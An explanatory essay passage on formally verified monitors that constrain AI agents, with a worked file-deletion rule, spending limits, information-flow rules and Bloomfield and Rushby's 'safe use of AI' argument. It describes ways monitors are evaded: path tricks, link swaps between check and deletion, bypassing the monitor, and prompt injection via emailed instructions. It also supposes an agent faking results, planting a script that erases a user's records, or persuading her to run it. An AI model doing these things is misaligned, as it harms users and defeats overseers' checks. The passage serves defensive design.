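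ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has dropped a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes, although existing projects can finish. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists an active project at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

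ARIA cited the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not a failed experiment, as its reasons for abandoning the gatekeeper. With its new focus, the programme will probably provide little direct evidence on whether a world model can bound an AI that deals with people.

Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start, because a program and its inputs can be modelled completely, while a society cannot. Ammann cites an earlier US military programme in which verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a helicopter with people on board.

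### A proved rule about deleting files

A monitor for a software agent can work much like the braking monitor. It stands between the agent and the operating system, and checks each request against an *authorisation rule*, which defines what the agent may do. Suppose Ana asks an agent to tidy the folder /home/ana/project, and the rule is that it must never delete a file anywhere else:

1. The agent asks to delete a file.
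2. The monitor works out where the file really is.
3. If the file is inside the project folder, the monitor passes the request to the operating system. Otherwise, it refuses.

The invariant "the agent has deleted nothing outside the folder" is true at the start. A refused request deletes nothing, and an approved request deletes only a file inside the folder, so the invariant stays true after any number of requests. The proof does not depend on which language model the agent uses or what instructions it has received.

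Most of the difficulty is in step 2. A carelessly written monitor might approve any location that starts with "/home/ana/project". That would include /home/ana/project-old, which is a different folder, and /home/ana/project/../taxes, where the two dots mean "go up one level". A link inside the project folder could also lead to a file elsewhere. If the agent could change such a link between the check and the deletion, the system would delete a different file from the one the monitor approved. Attempting a proof would expose these faults if the model of the file system included links and simultaneous events.

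The operating system also has to prevent the agent from bypassing the monitor, for example by running a program that deletes files directly. The rule has to cover more than deletion, because overwriting a file with blanks also destroys its contents.

Even a perfect proof of this rule would not rule out damage inside the folder. The agent could delete the only copy of Ana's data or replace her results with invented ones. It could also write a script in the project folder that erases her tax records when she runs it. The theorem would still be true, because the agent itself would have deleted nothing outside the folder.

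Another rule could make some of this damage reversible. Before each change, the monitor would save a copy of the file somewhere the agent cannot reach, and would refuse the change if there was no space left. Engineers could prove that every earlier version remains available, but Ana would still have to notice that something was wrong before she could restore the right one.

### Which properties suit a small monitor

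The file rule works because the monitor can decide each case from the request, the file system and its own records. A spending limit is similar. If an agent has a budget of £500 and has already spent £s, the monitor approves a payment of £p only if p is positive and s + p is at most 500. The total can then never exceed £500, as long as the monitor checks and records each payment as a single step. If it checked two payments of £300 before recording either, it could approve both.

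Rules about *information flow*, which govern where data may go, are also provable but can be much more restrictive. For example, a rule that nothing in a hospital's medical records may reach outsiders formally means that outsiders must receive the same messages whatever the records contain. Searching messages for copied text would not enforce this rule, because a language model can paraphrase the records.

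A simple monitor could instead block all outgoing messages once the agent has opened a record. Messages sent earlier cannot depend on what the records contain, so the rule holds as long as the agent has no other way to communicate. But the monitor would also block a harmless reply to a visitor asking about parking. The hospital could reduce this problem by answering the public with a separate agent that has no access to records.

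Access rules don't stop an attacker from manipulating an authorised agent. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. But an agent working for a user already has them. If it reads an email containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follows them, the monitor will detect only permitted requests from an authorised agent.

This kind of monitor is not suited to checking truthfulness, because checking a claim requires knowledge of the world. A small program could confirm that a quotation appears in a given document, but not that the document is accurate or that the quotation is fair. Good judgement is even harder to check, because nobody can write down in advance the right decision for every situation.

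Some demanding tasks have a complete specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from one language to another, where the new program must behave like the original. A proof that it does would show that the AI had done the job correctly and had caused no damage of a specified kind.

### The safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Safe use applies their dependability perspective to AI in general and builds protections around an untrusted component, while "safe AI" relies on the AI itself being trustworthy. They observe that as AI takes over more of a system, developers rely more on its trustworthiness, and they think this is the wrong response.

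Bloomfield and Rushby's main reason is that hazards come from the application. The same language model might write appointment letters in one hospital system and order medicines in another. The second system needs a limit on doses, which engineers could not derive by studying the language model alone. A conventional program could enforce the limit, and engineers can work out how reliable that program has to be. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect training to leave a huge number of individually rare defects in any large language model, so they consider external checks essential.

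Their approach works best for systems with a specific purpose. They acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify and check for general office work or research. An AI may also be dangerous because it does exactly what a malicious user asks. In such cases the checker will often have to be another AI, and they want it to be different from the AI it checks and demonstrably more reliable. But its approval would not be a proof unless engineers could prove something about this second AI.

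In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but says it is "not actually a substitute" for work on AI safety. Verified checks can limit what an agent does with files and money, but other methods are needed for its advice and judgement.

Bloomfield and Rushby also regard human-level general AI as remote and call long-term existential risks speculative. ARIA, by contrast, changed its programme because AI was advancing faster than expected. The file-deletion proof holds however capable the agent becomes, so the case for external checks does not depend on who is right. But a more capable agent might be better at finding actions the rule does not cover, such as persuading Ana to run the script.
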